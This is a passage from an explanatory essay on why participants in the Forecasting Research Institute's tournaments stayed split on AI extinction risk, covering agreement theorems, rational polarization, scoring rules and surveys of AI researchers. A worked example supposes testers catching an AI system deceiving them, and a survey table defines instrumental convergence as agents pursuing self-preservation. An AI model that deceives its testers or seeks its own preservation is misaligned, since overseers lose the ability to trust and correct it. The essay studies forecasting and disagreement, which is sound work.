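| Forecasts are common knowledge | Roughly: teams saw each other's forecasts, but nobody could answer the last revisions | Roughly: participants knew each other's probabilities |
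| People report what they believe | No sign of lying, but no way to reward accuracy about 2100 | No sign of lying; FRI paid by the hour |
| People calculate as Bayesians | No: some forecasts were exactly zero | No: one skeptic admitted to a tenfold change with little logic |
| Each trusts the other's reasoning | Doubtful | No: each side distrusted the other's method |
| People share a prior | Doubtful | Almost certainly not |

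The lack of strict common knowledge matters little, because forecasts moved so slowly that last month's were a good guide to this month's. People did make calculation errors, but random errors would have pushed them in all directions instead of keeping two groups apart.

The common prior is the assumption that most plainly fails, and the best evidence is how the 2023 participants expected to react to future events. A common prior fixes both the starting probability of a catastrophe and how likely each piece of evidence would be in every state, so people with the same information must agree on how much a new fact should count. The participants disagreed even about whether explosive economic growth should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Private information could in principle explain this, since the same fact can mean different things to people who know different things. But in two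 months of shared reading and argument, someone would probably have identified the missing information, and the exchange revealed a difference in outlook instead.

The assumption that each side trusts the other's reasoning fails nearly as plainly. Aumann's theorem requires a skeptic to treat the concerned group's 20% as a summary of evidence the skeptic hasn't seen, and a skeptic who distrusts that group's method won't. We can't tell from the forecasts whether distrust or a difference in priors is responsible, because either would lead a person to understand the other side's number without changing their own forecast.

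It is harder to tell why XPT participants still disagreed, because they had much less time for each question. Some may have had similar enough priors to agree but never exchanged the information that would have led them to do so. That explanation is weaker for the 2023 group, who had the time and were paid to use it.

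## How rational people can stay apart or move further apart

People with different priors may never agree just by exchanging opinions, but shared evidence can bring them together. In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when this happens, which Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". FRI's participants had a good deal of common data and still disagreed. They may have been irrational or too opinionated, or they may have needed more data. Rational people may also be able to interpret the data they had in more than one way.

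### What the merging theorem requires

Nielsen and Stewart set out the theorem's conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people, here called Nora and Tom, see the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question on which they have an opinion. If Nora gives zero probability to every event that Tom gives zero probability, she must be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink towards zero. If Tom also gives zero probability to every event that Nora gives zero probability, he must be certain of it too.

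The theorem doesn't require Nora and Tom to start with similar probabilities. One could begin at 0.1% and the other at 25%. But it doesn't limit how long they might take to agree, and the evidence that settles whether AI causes extinction by 2100 may not arrive before 2100.

Nielsen and Stewart object to the condition about zeros, which mathematicians call absolute continuity, because it is a poor measure of how much people disagree. Two people who give an event probabilities of 0% and 0.0001% violate it, while two who give 1% and 99% do not. The condition is also hard to justify for continuous quantities, which have so many possible values that everyone must give some of them a probability of zero. They prove that under a weaker condition, Nora must be certain that she and Tom will either reach consensus or polarize, but she need not expect consensus.

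This matters less for forecasts of a short list of events. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge, quoting two other theorists, that in such cases the condition only rules out dogmatism. The condition may have failed for the few XPT participants who answered exactly zero, but that failure doesn't explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

### When nobody is sure how to read the evidence

The requirement that evidence eventually settles every question is harder to meet. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study people who see endless signals about some fact but never the fact itself.

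In Acemoglu and colleagues' simplest example, the truth is either A or B, and each signal is either *a* or *b*. If two people both know that signals match the truth 70% of the time, they will both learn the truth and agree. The researchers then suppose that each person assigns a tiny probability to the signals carrying no information.

Suppose Nora is almost sure that the signals match the truth between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, and Tom is almost sure that they match it between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each expects to learn the truth from a very long series of signals, and expects the other to miss it. If 70% of the signals are *a*, Nora becomes nearly certain of A. Tom did not expect that frequency from informative signals, so he decides that they are uninformative and returns to his prior. If their priors for A were one-third and two-thirds, their final beliefs will be about a third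 or more apart, whatever the frequency turns out to be. Reducing each person's initial doubt about their own range does not bring their final beliefs closer together.

People can reasonably doubt a signal that appears too often. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a faulty instrument. A skeptic about AI risk might likewise start to doubt the tests if every test of every model found dangerous behaviour.

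However, the result depends on people treating surprising frequencies as unlikely but not extremely unlikely. If their probabilities for such frequencies fall off as fast as the tails of a normal distribution, small doubts produce only small disagreements. Even where disagreement eventually returns, people with small doubts nearly agree for a long time first. FRI's participants had seen little evidence that bore directly on extinction, so a theorem about unlimited data can't be the main reason they disagreed in 2023. But the theorem does weaken the hope that more data will eventually bring them together.

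### One discovery, two directions

Shared evidence can also push people further apart, even when they update on it correctly. Nielsen and Stewart give an extreme example, adapted here to rain. Nora thinks there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, and Tom thinks there is a 90% chance. Before they toss a fair coin, both give a 50% chance to a "match", meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. The coin lands heads, so a match now requires rain. Nora therefore lowers her probability of a match to 10%, and Tom raises his to 90%.

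Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, work out when rational people can move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on a third matter they disagree about. In the example, that matter is the rain. For AI risk, it could be what it means when testers find a fault.

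Suppose that Nora and Tom each give a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that testers then catch an AI system deceiving them. On one theory, a discovered fault is a sign of worse faults that nobody has found. On the other, discovered faults get repaired, so testers are more likely to catch deception if no catastrophe is coming. Nora and Tom agree that learning which theory is true would not by itself change the chance of a catastrophe, and they both accept the following chances of a discovery.

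| Theory | Chance of the discovery if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered faults signal worse hidden ones | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Discovery leads to repair | 20% | 40% | 1/2 |

Nora gives the hidden-faults theory 90% and Tom gives it 10%.

- For Nora, the chance of the discovery is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38% if a catastrophe is coming and 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% if not. Her likelihood ratio is 38/22, or about 1.73, which takes her from 5% to about 8.3%.
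- For Tom, the two chances are the other way round. His likelihood ratio is 22/38, or about 0.58, which takes him from 5% to about 3.0%.

A person who gave each theory 50% would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their estimate would stay at 5%. An observer might think this person had ignored the news.

More tests would not resolve Nora and Tom's disagreement. Suppose testers run a great many, each with the chances in the table, and catch deception in 40% of them. Both would expect this rate either if a catastrophe is coming and the hidden-faults theory is true, or if no catastrophe is coming and the repair theory is true. Nora's initial probabilities for these two combinations were 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% and 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, so her probability of catastrophe ends at 4.5/14, or 32%. Tom's were 0.5% and 85.5%, so his ends at 0.6%. They now agree on how likely the next test is to catch deception,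 but Nora's probability of catastrophe is more than fifty times Tom's.

One complaint about such models is that a theorist can explain almost any reaction by inventing a suitable background theory afterwards. Jern and colleagues partly accept this. They reinterpret several famous polarization experiments this way, but claim only that the experiments don't prove irrationality, since nobody knows what the participants assumed. They also note that some behaviour would be irrational under any background theory, such as a gambler growing more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

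Jern and colleagues tested people's reasoning more directly in an online experiment with 417 participants. Participants saw how common four fictional diseases were, then two conflicting test results for a patient. In one condition, one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one, so participants had reason to dismiss the rare-disease result as an error and become more certain of their initial diagnosis. In another, they should have become less certain under Bayes' rule. In both conditions, more people moved in the direction implied by Bayes' rule than in a control group, but many did not. The most common response in the first condition was to become less certain, unless the researchers had first asked which test was more likely to be accurate. Some people can polarize for good reasons, but this experiment doesn't establish that they usually do.

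Bayes' rule covers how people change their probabilities but not where they start, so Nielsen and Stewart's examples are only as reasonable as the starting probabilities. Someone who thinks a body of evidence supports just one set of probabilities can object that Nora or Tom started with the wrong probability of rain. Similarly, two FRI participants could both have updated correctly even if one started with an unreasonable view.

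### Why whole groups might move apart

Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, distinguish polarization between two people from polarization across a population. It is easy to explain why some pair of people moves apart, but harder to explain why the people who already hold a view are the ones who interpret new evidence as supporting it.

In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, participants read about a false alarm that had put the United States on heightened readiness for nuclear war for three minutes, until officials noticed the mistake. People who already thought nuclear deterrence made the country safer became more convinced, and so did people who thought it made the country less safe. Either reaction makes sense on its own, because the warning system had failed but the safeguards had worked. Plous concluded that the participants were biased, because their reactions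 matched their initial opinions.

Benoît and Dubra argue that unbiased people could show the same pattern if they had formed their opinions on similar evidence. Most of Plous's participants already knew about the false alarm. Those who thought safeguards mattered most would have come to trust deterrence because of such incidents, and another would increase their trust. Those who worried more about failures would have come to oppose it because of such incidents too.

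When Nora and Tom both forecast 5%, nobody could have predicted from their forecasts how each would react to a discovery. The first discovery moves Nora to 8.3% and Tom to 3.0%, and a second moves them to 13.0% and 1.8%. The second discovery raises the higher forecast and lowers the lower one because the first had already separated their forecasts according to the theory each holds.

This account predicts that polarization will be strongest among experts who know the same evidence but disagree about what it means. It should disappear when the evidence is of an unfamiliar kind, because people's reactions to it will then have little to do with how they formed their opinions. Benoît and Dubra find some support in earlier experiments, including a 1993 study in which participants polarized over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, where the arguments may have been less familiar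 to them. They warn that these experiments were not designed to test their theory.

They also point out that several studies found polarization when participants described how their views had changed, but not when researchers compared ratings from before and after. FRI compared forecasts from before and after, and found no polarization.

A more serious problem with using their model to explain FRI's results is that it keeps the common prior. Its experts disagree only because they have different private information about matters such as the value of safeguards. They would agree if they shared that information, and the 2023 participants had two months to do so.

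### Polarization that people can see coming

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst argues that all these models miss an important feature of real polarization, which is that people can often predict which way an activity will change their minds. Someone who joins a group of like-minded people can expect to come out with stronger views. The martingale property rules this out for a standard Bayesian. If Nora expects to be at 10% next month, she should be at 10% now. With different background theories, Nora and Tom can expect to move apart, but neither can expect their own forecast to rise.

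Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person can't be sure how to respond to it. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* identifies the standard assumption he gives up, roughly that people always know exactly what evidence they have received.

Looking for a flaw in an opponent's argument is an example. If Tom finds one, he knows the argument is flawed. If he doesn't, the argument may be sound or he may have missed the flaw. Suppose he starts at 50% that there is a flaw, and would find half of all flaws, so he has a 25% chance of finding one. After an unsuccessful search, Bayes' rule would put him at one-third. If he is unsure how thorough his search was and only comes down to 40%, his average estimate after searching is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%. So before he reads the argument, he can expect to think worse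 of it afterward. Searching still makes him more accurate, since his expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the main difficulty is explaining why Tom doesn't correct for a five-point drift he can foresee. The skeptic who raised their forecast tenfold in 2023 because they expected to raise it later anyway made this kind of correction. Dorst can answer that people often don't know how large the correction should be when they need to make it. That is plausible for ordinary political arguments, but less so for superforecasters, who have had years of practice at noticing such patterns in their own forecasts. His account also predicts drift, whereas FRI's participants mostly stayed near their original forecasts.

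### How to detect motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence to favor the conclusion they want. This can produce the same forecasts as an honest difference in background theories, so researchers would need more than forecasts to tell the two apart.

One way to check for motivated reasoning is to ask people how they would react to each possible answer. If the tester had found nothing in the first test, Nora's forecast would have fallen from 5% to 4.0% and Tom's would have risen to 6.2%. A motivated version of Nora might raise her forecast either way, treating a discovery as proof of danger and a clean test as proof that the AI hides its faults well. FRI collected nearly the data needed for this check in 2023, when it asked participants how various events would change their forecasts. But if it calculated the forecast for a "no" from the other answers, as it did for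 its imaginary forecaster Alice, the "yes" and "no" forecasts would balance automatically and the check could not detect motivated reasoning.

The directions of those answers still count somewhat against motivated reasoning. If people read evidence to suit their side, the two groups should have disagreed with each other about whether explosive economic growth would raise or lower the risk, but members of each group disagreed among themselves. In the hour-long question about AI-caused disasters, the groups' medians would also have moved closer together after the disasters. However, the concerned group's answers about disasters were unstable, and people may react differently to real events than they say they will.

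A stronger test would measure background theories before the evidence arrives. Researchers could ask people whether finding a fault usually means there are worse ones or leads to repair, for aircraft and power stations as well as AI. If background theories explain the disagreement, people's answers should predict their reactions better than their group does. Someone who holds the repair theory about aircraft but drops it for AI, where it would weaken their case, may have chosen their theory to fit their conclusion, or may think that AI is different. Plous asked people a similar question, whether the breakdown or the working safeguards mattered more, and their answers predicted which way they moved. *Rational Irrationality* applies the idea to climate change, fitting models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data to find what drives polarization. FRI collected no such answers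 about subjects other than AI.

Researchers could also randomly assign participants to read different evidence. Benoît and Dubra's model implies that unfamiliar evidence should not push the two sides apart, and that evidence about the background theory should bring them together. They suggest that such evidence may often reduce disagreement more than further facts about the disputed question would. For AI, one group could read a history of what happened after engineers found faults in earlier technologies, and another could read more arguments about AI itself. If the history changed people's views about faults but not their reactions to the next discovered deception, background theories would be a poor explanation. Neither of FRI's exchanges randomly assigned participants to different evidence.

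## Time, format and rewards: what participants and scoring rules show

XPT participants have suggested more mundane reasons for the stalemate than different priors or ambiguous evidence. Some say they were worn out by the time they met the other side, and others say comment threads were a poor place to argue about such a complicated subject. The rewards were also odd, because nobody could pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100.

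### What participants remember

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement of the results, a reader asked why so few people had changed their minds. One participant blamed "attrition of effort and incentives". By the time FRI merged the teams, people had been taking part for months, and FRI no longer required them to post on the forum, as it had in the first team stage. Another participant largely agreed. The first participant then added that other reasons were stronger, such as biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had produced "tribal stubbornness".

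A third participant doubted the format. They had often changed their mind in conversation, but weren't sure they ever had in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament they wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind each disagreement.

Another participant found that everything took longer than expected. One initial forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes. FRI asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions, and at that pace, first answers to 15 would take more than 22 hours. Feedback from teammates often took over a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the details. They thought teams of three to five would have worked better than a dozen mostly anonymous teammates.

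Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, thought the discussion went on too long. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he felt that after a couple of weeks his team had said most of what was worth saying. He also thought that reading other teams' summaries added very little.

Some participants remember the exchange as more successful. One expert recalled getting quite a few people to raise their risk estimates by pointing out things they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions, but accepted that the overall change was small. Another participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, whereas fatigue should have made later discussions worse.

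McCluskey himself first put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control at 0.01%. He raised it to 2% after someone suggested that an alien invasion would count and the organisers confirmed that it would. This multiplied his odds by about 204, almost exactly the update that the median skeptic in the 2023 project would have needed to reach the concerned group's median. Part of the change came from learning what the question covered, but the update still suggests that the XPT's clumsy written format could convey an argument when the reader found it both new and plausible.

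These accounts come from a handful of the 169 participants, and most of these accounts were written after it was known that few minds had changed. They are fairly good evidence about working conditions, since several people independently describe slow and patchy discussion, but much weaker evidence about why so few people changed their minds. Someone who wasn't persuaded can't easily tell whether a livelier discussion would have persuaded them, and it is more comfortable to blame tiredness than stubbornness. Tiredness also doesn't easily explain why few of the most active participants changed their minds.

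### Who was left at the end

In the XPT, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the paper's versions that Claude produced for The Unjournal, quotes the journal version as saying that 111 people completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts. It also quotes an overall dropout rate of roughly 34% from the working paper. A language model's unverified quotations need some caution, but these figures are consistent, since losing 17 of 89 superforecasters and 41 of 80 experts gives those two rates and 34% overall.

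As experts left, the ratio of superforecasters to experts rose from about 1.1 at the start to about 1.8 among those who finished. If the 32 AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 remained to argue their case to 72 superforecasters. McCluskey suspected that the superforecasters' greater numbers created mild peer pressure against the experts' position.

This helps explain why superforecasters may have heard little from people who knew the subject. It doesn't explain why the remaining experts kept their higher estimates while surrounded by people who disagreed with them. If peer pressure had been strong, those experts should have lowered their estimates.

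### More hours and live conversation in 2023

FRI's 2023 project addressed many of these complaints by giving participants a single subject, active moderators and regular video calls with the other side. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31, but the two groups still ended far apart.

The skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group but moved less. On the log-odds scale, their median moved by 0.26 doublings, compared with 0.42 for the concerned group. This suggests that shortage of time was not the main problem, but it is only a rough test because the two groups differed in many other ways. A better test would compare each person's hours with their change, within each group.

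Eighty hours, or two full working weeks, should be enough to understand the main arguments about AI risk. It may be far too little to change someone's sense of how the world usually works, if that sense comes from a whole career. In the XPT, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours, over twice as long, working directly on causes related to existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

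Participants also spent only part of these hours talking to the other side. With one call every two weeks, a participant in the 2023 project would have had only about four live conversations with an opponent. Much of the remaining time went on reading, writing and forecasting. The median skeptic worked about as many hours as FRI was willing to pay for, so the total may reflect the budget more than when people ran out of things to discuss.

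Neither exchange can show what many more hours of discussion would do, because FRI didn't randomly assign some people to more hours. It also didn't compare online discussion with meetings in person. A useful experiment would give some pairs ten hours and others 200, and have some pairs in each group meet in person for a week. Face to face, people find it easier to notice confusion and ask a quick question, but they may find it harder to concede a point.

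According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version of the XPT paper discusses whether more opinions would have converged in a Delphi process, in which people exchange forecasts and reasons anonymously over several rounds. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The paper suggests that this may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily in private and when they haven't publicly committed to a position. The participant who complained about anonymous usernames wanted the opposite. Both could be right, since people may work harder for teammates they know and still prefer to back down where those teammates can't see it.

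### The cost of a wrong forecast about extinction

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people by comparing their forecasts with what happened. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the prize if it happened, and if it didn't, the prize for a forecast about 2100 would come after most participants had died.

Even a prize that somebody could pay would give forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities. Under a quadratic score, often called a Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *r* should expect a penalty of

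*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever they report. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The rule therefore rewards honesty, but only slightly. Someone who believes 1% but reports 0.1% raises their expected penalty from 0.0099 to 0.009981, so a tenfold understatement adds 0.000081 on a scale from 0 to 1.

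The table converts this cost into money, supposing that the whole scale is worth $10,000.

| Belief | Report | Expected cost | Out of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | $0.81 |
| 50% | 49.1% | 0.000081 | $0.81 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.000686 | $6.86 |
| 20% | 0.12% | 0.0395 | $395 |

The third row covers the whole gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters. If the experts completely convinced a superforecaster who then did not bother to change the number, that superforecaster would lose less than $7. The reward is much larger for the gap in the 2023 project, but FRI paid those participants by the hour.

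A logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities than a quadratic score. Its penalty for reporting 0.1% instead of 1% is about 87 times its penalty for reporting 49.1% instead of 50%, while the quadratic score penalizes both errors equally. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists the choice of scoring rule among ten challenges for forecasting tournaments on existential risk, because a poor rule won't encourage people to distinguish carefully between tiny probabilities. However, no scoring rule can help until there is an outcome to score.

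### Paying people to predict each other

Shortly before the XPT, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring as their main remedy. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can score the predictions within days, even if the forecasts are about 2100.

This can reward accuracy indirectly. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully and report its honest conclusion, the best way to predict that conclusion may be to study the question just as carefully. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer.

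There are other equilibria. If everyone expects the others to copy a well-known published figure, each person's best response is to copy it too, even if it is nonsense. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

The XPT's background material on AI included figures that could have served this purpose. One participant suspected that many others had taken one of them, Toby Ord's 10%, as the highest respectable answer. A reader who checked the material counted seven earlier forecasts or surveys, four of which gave 5%. But the superforecasters' figure was 0.38%, so they didn't settle on either number.

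The experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but doesn't extend to forecasts of AI risk. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which Karger and others randomly assigned people to three groups. The first gave forecasts without a scoring incentive, the second earned money for accuracy about real outcomes, and the third, the reciprocal scoring group, earned money for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and slightly less accurate than the second, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

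However, the superforecasters in that experiment were rewarded for accuracy about real outcomes, so participants were predicting people who had good reason to find the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that this is closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome, than to two teams scoring each other. For extinction by 2100, neither team can be scored on the outcome, so the experiment can't show that their predictions of each other would still reflect the real risk.

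### How these rewards could leave opinions unchanged

Accounts differ on how the XPT applied reciprocal scoring. McCluskey remembered that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored his forecasts on long-range questions by how well they matched the median of participants he hadn't interacted with. FRI describes rewards for "predictions of the predictions of other participants", which suggests that participants gave these predictions separately from their own forecasts. The 2022 proposal also pairs each forecast with a second question about what others will say.

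If people gave one answer for their own forecast and another for the other group's, a superforecaster could earn money by correctly predicting that the experts would say 3%, while leaving their own forecast at 0.38%. The reward gives them a reason to learn what the other side thinks, but not to agree with it. This is a problem in any dispute between people with different priors. The argument for reciprocal scoring depends on the assumption that a person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about what other careful people will conclude, and participants who know they are facing skeptics or worriers have no reason to believe that.

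If FRI instead scored people's own forecasts against other participants' medians, changing one's mind could cost money. A superforecaster persuaded by an expert would have to move away from the group median they were trying to match. McCluskey worried that this encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence they found hard to explain. But the financial penalty would have been tiny. Under a quadratic score, the penalty for reporting 3% when the median is 0.4% is 0.000676, or $6.76 out of $10,000. McCluskey thought the incentives might have been too weak to override either a wish to be accurate or ideological dogmatism.

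Using these scores to decide whom to believe raises another problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could be because careful thinkers see less danger, but it could also be because of who took part. Of the roughly 159 people who answered the question about extinction from AI, 88 were superforecasters, most of whom gave low numbers. If people use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's, those with low estimates will predict such a group well, whether or not the group is right.

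Karger and colleagues want evidence that such scores reduce noise or bias, or predict things that researchers can check. One of their signs of success is less "excessive volatility" in people's estimates of existential risk. So from the start they saw some movement in forecasts as an error that good incentives should remove, although they also hoped that the two sides would learn from each other.

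FRI's prizes for persuasive explanations had a different weakness. They rewarded the writer of an argument but not the readers who changed their minds. The prizes may well have improved the explanations, but McCluskey, for one, gave them little attention. Paying readers to update would be worse, because they could collect the money just by typing a new number. FRI wanted explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but no judge could tell whether they had done so for questions about 2100.

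Participants wrote five million words despite the poor rewards. One said they had kept going because they had made a commitment, believed in forecasting and wanted the money. Weak rewards are therefore a better explanation for why people didn't revise their numbers at the end than for any lack of effort. Because this explanation would apply to both sides, and to the 2023 project as well as the XPT, comparing the two studies can't test it. Testing it would take an experiment that varied the reward for the same question.

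### Do missing rewards push forecasts down?

Some readers of the XPT results made a stronger claim, that forecasts of extinction are biased downward because no one could be paid if it happened. If FRI had promised to pay forecasters in 2100, it could have done so only if people survived, so a forecaster who cared only about the prize would have ignored the case in which everyone dies. In the remaining case, the penalty for a forecast of *r* is *r*², which is smallest when *r* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Astral Codex Ten reports a suspicion that superforecasters, who are used to tournaments and prediction markets, might unintentionally forecast too low for this reason. Experts might likewise be protecting their prestige or reputation.

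Alexander doesn't think this accounts for the results. Most of the money didn't depend on predicting extinction. He also thinks reasonable people with good track records can give honest answers when they have no incentive either way. He doubts anyone would fine-tune a forecast of 0.4% or 3% for a tiny amount of money or credibility.

His strongest point is about where the money went. No prize depended on survival, so nobody could profit by reporting zero. The small stakes he points to make deliberate shading unlikely, but they also gave participants almost no financial reason to correct a number that had come to seem wrong.

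Superforecasters may have kept a habit of giving low numbers from earlier tournaments, which would help explain why they resisted raising their forecasts. But a pull toward zero should also have lowered the experts' forecasts during their four months in the same tournament, and those stayed several times higher on AI. Superforecasters also gave numbers no lower than the experts' for extinction from causes outside human control. If they automatically marked down any outcome after which nobody could collect a reward, their number should have been lower there too, although the records of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave less room for habit to affect the forecast.

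FRI could test for the habit directly in the simulated worlds that Morris describes, where researchers could pay people for correctly forecasting that everyone dies. FRI could tell half the forecasters that all prizes are void if the simulated population goes extinct, and see whether that half gives lower probabilities of extinction.

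## Do arguments about AI risk get across? Surveys, text analysis and experiments

More time and better prizes would have done little to change FRI participants' forecasts if the arguments weren't getting across. An argument can leave a forecast unchanged because the forecaster has never heard it, has misunderstood it, or understands it well enough to explain it but gives it little weight. The forecast looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to measure separately what people have heard of, what they can restate, and what happens to their estimates when someone makes the case to them.

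### How many AI experts know the arguments

Scott Alexander thought even some of the XPT's AI experts might have been new to the case for AI extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some reason to take this seriously. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most respondents were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

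| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals | 63% |
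| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the case the concerned group made in 2023. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term well or fairly well. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which his own table contradicts.)

Field also found that people who knew the terms were more concerned, but the relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

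Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The correlation can't establish this, because people may worry about AI first and then read about it. A person's job could also explain both the knowledge and the worry, since safety researchers need the vocabulary for their work and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. In Field's sample, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (three or four people) thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The averages he reports for safety researchers fit a group of seven, none of whom can have agreed with that statement. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%.

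People can also know an argument without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many of them must have encountered something like instrumental convergence, or worked it out themselves, without learning safety researchers' term for it.

People can also be concerned about AI risk and still think it is overstated. In the same survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and considers that a lot could consistently hold both views.

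### What happens when people hear the case

Field also tested whether reading an argument changes people's views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages and compared their agreement with nine statements before and after reading it. Three of the passages warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

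Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, the study could easily miss a difference of 25 percentage points in the share of people who changed their answers, so the result is weak evidence that reading has no effect. It fits badly with Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity is the main problem, because a good introduction should then have moved at least some people noticeably, although five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. Some readers clearly took in the passage and rejected it. One objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, and another saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

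A longer session in front of a more receptive audience had a clearer effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

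Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the survey before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. People who said they had known less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimate.

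| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

There was no comparison group, and without a later survey nobody knows whether the change lasted. One of the two authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to someone argue for a conclusion may feel some pressure to report moving toward it, even anonymously.

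The pattern by familiarity has a further weakness, because respondents rated their familiarity only after the event. People who found much of the talk new and convincing might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. This could produce part of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

Still, familiarity probably makes some difference. People who have already heard an argument have usually adjusted their estimates to it, whether by a lot or hardly at all, and hearing it again gives them little new evidence. Their lack of movement doesn't show that the argument never persuaded them. Before the talk, the more familiar people in the Harvard audience gave about the same estimates as the less familiar ones, whereas in Field's survey greater familiarity went with greater concern. This difference suggests that the correlation depends a good deal on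 who attends or responds.

The result for experts is much weaker than it looks in the table. Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each person who moved was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time. And if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who knew "a great deal" (22%), there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. So we can't conclude that experts move down, or that they differ from well-read members of the public. Kestin and Soares speculate that experts may have responded to one of the counterarguments, that language models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. That would mean the experts were open to persuasion, in this case by an argument that the risk is lower.

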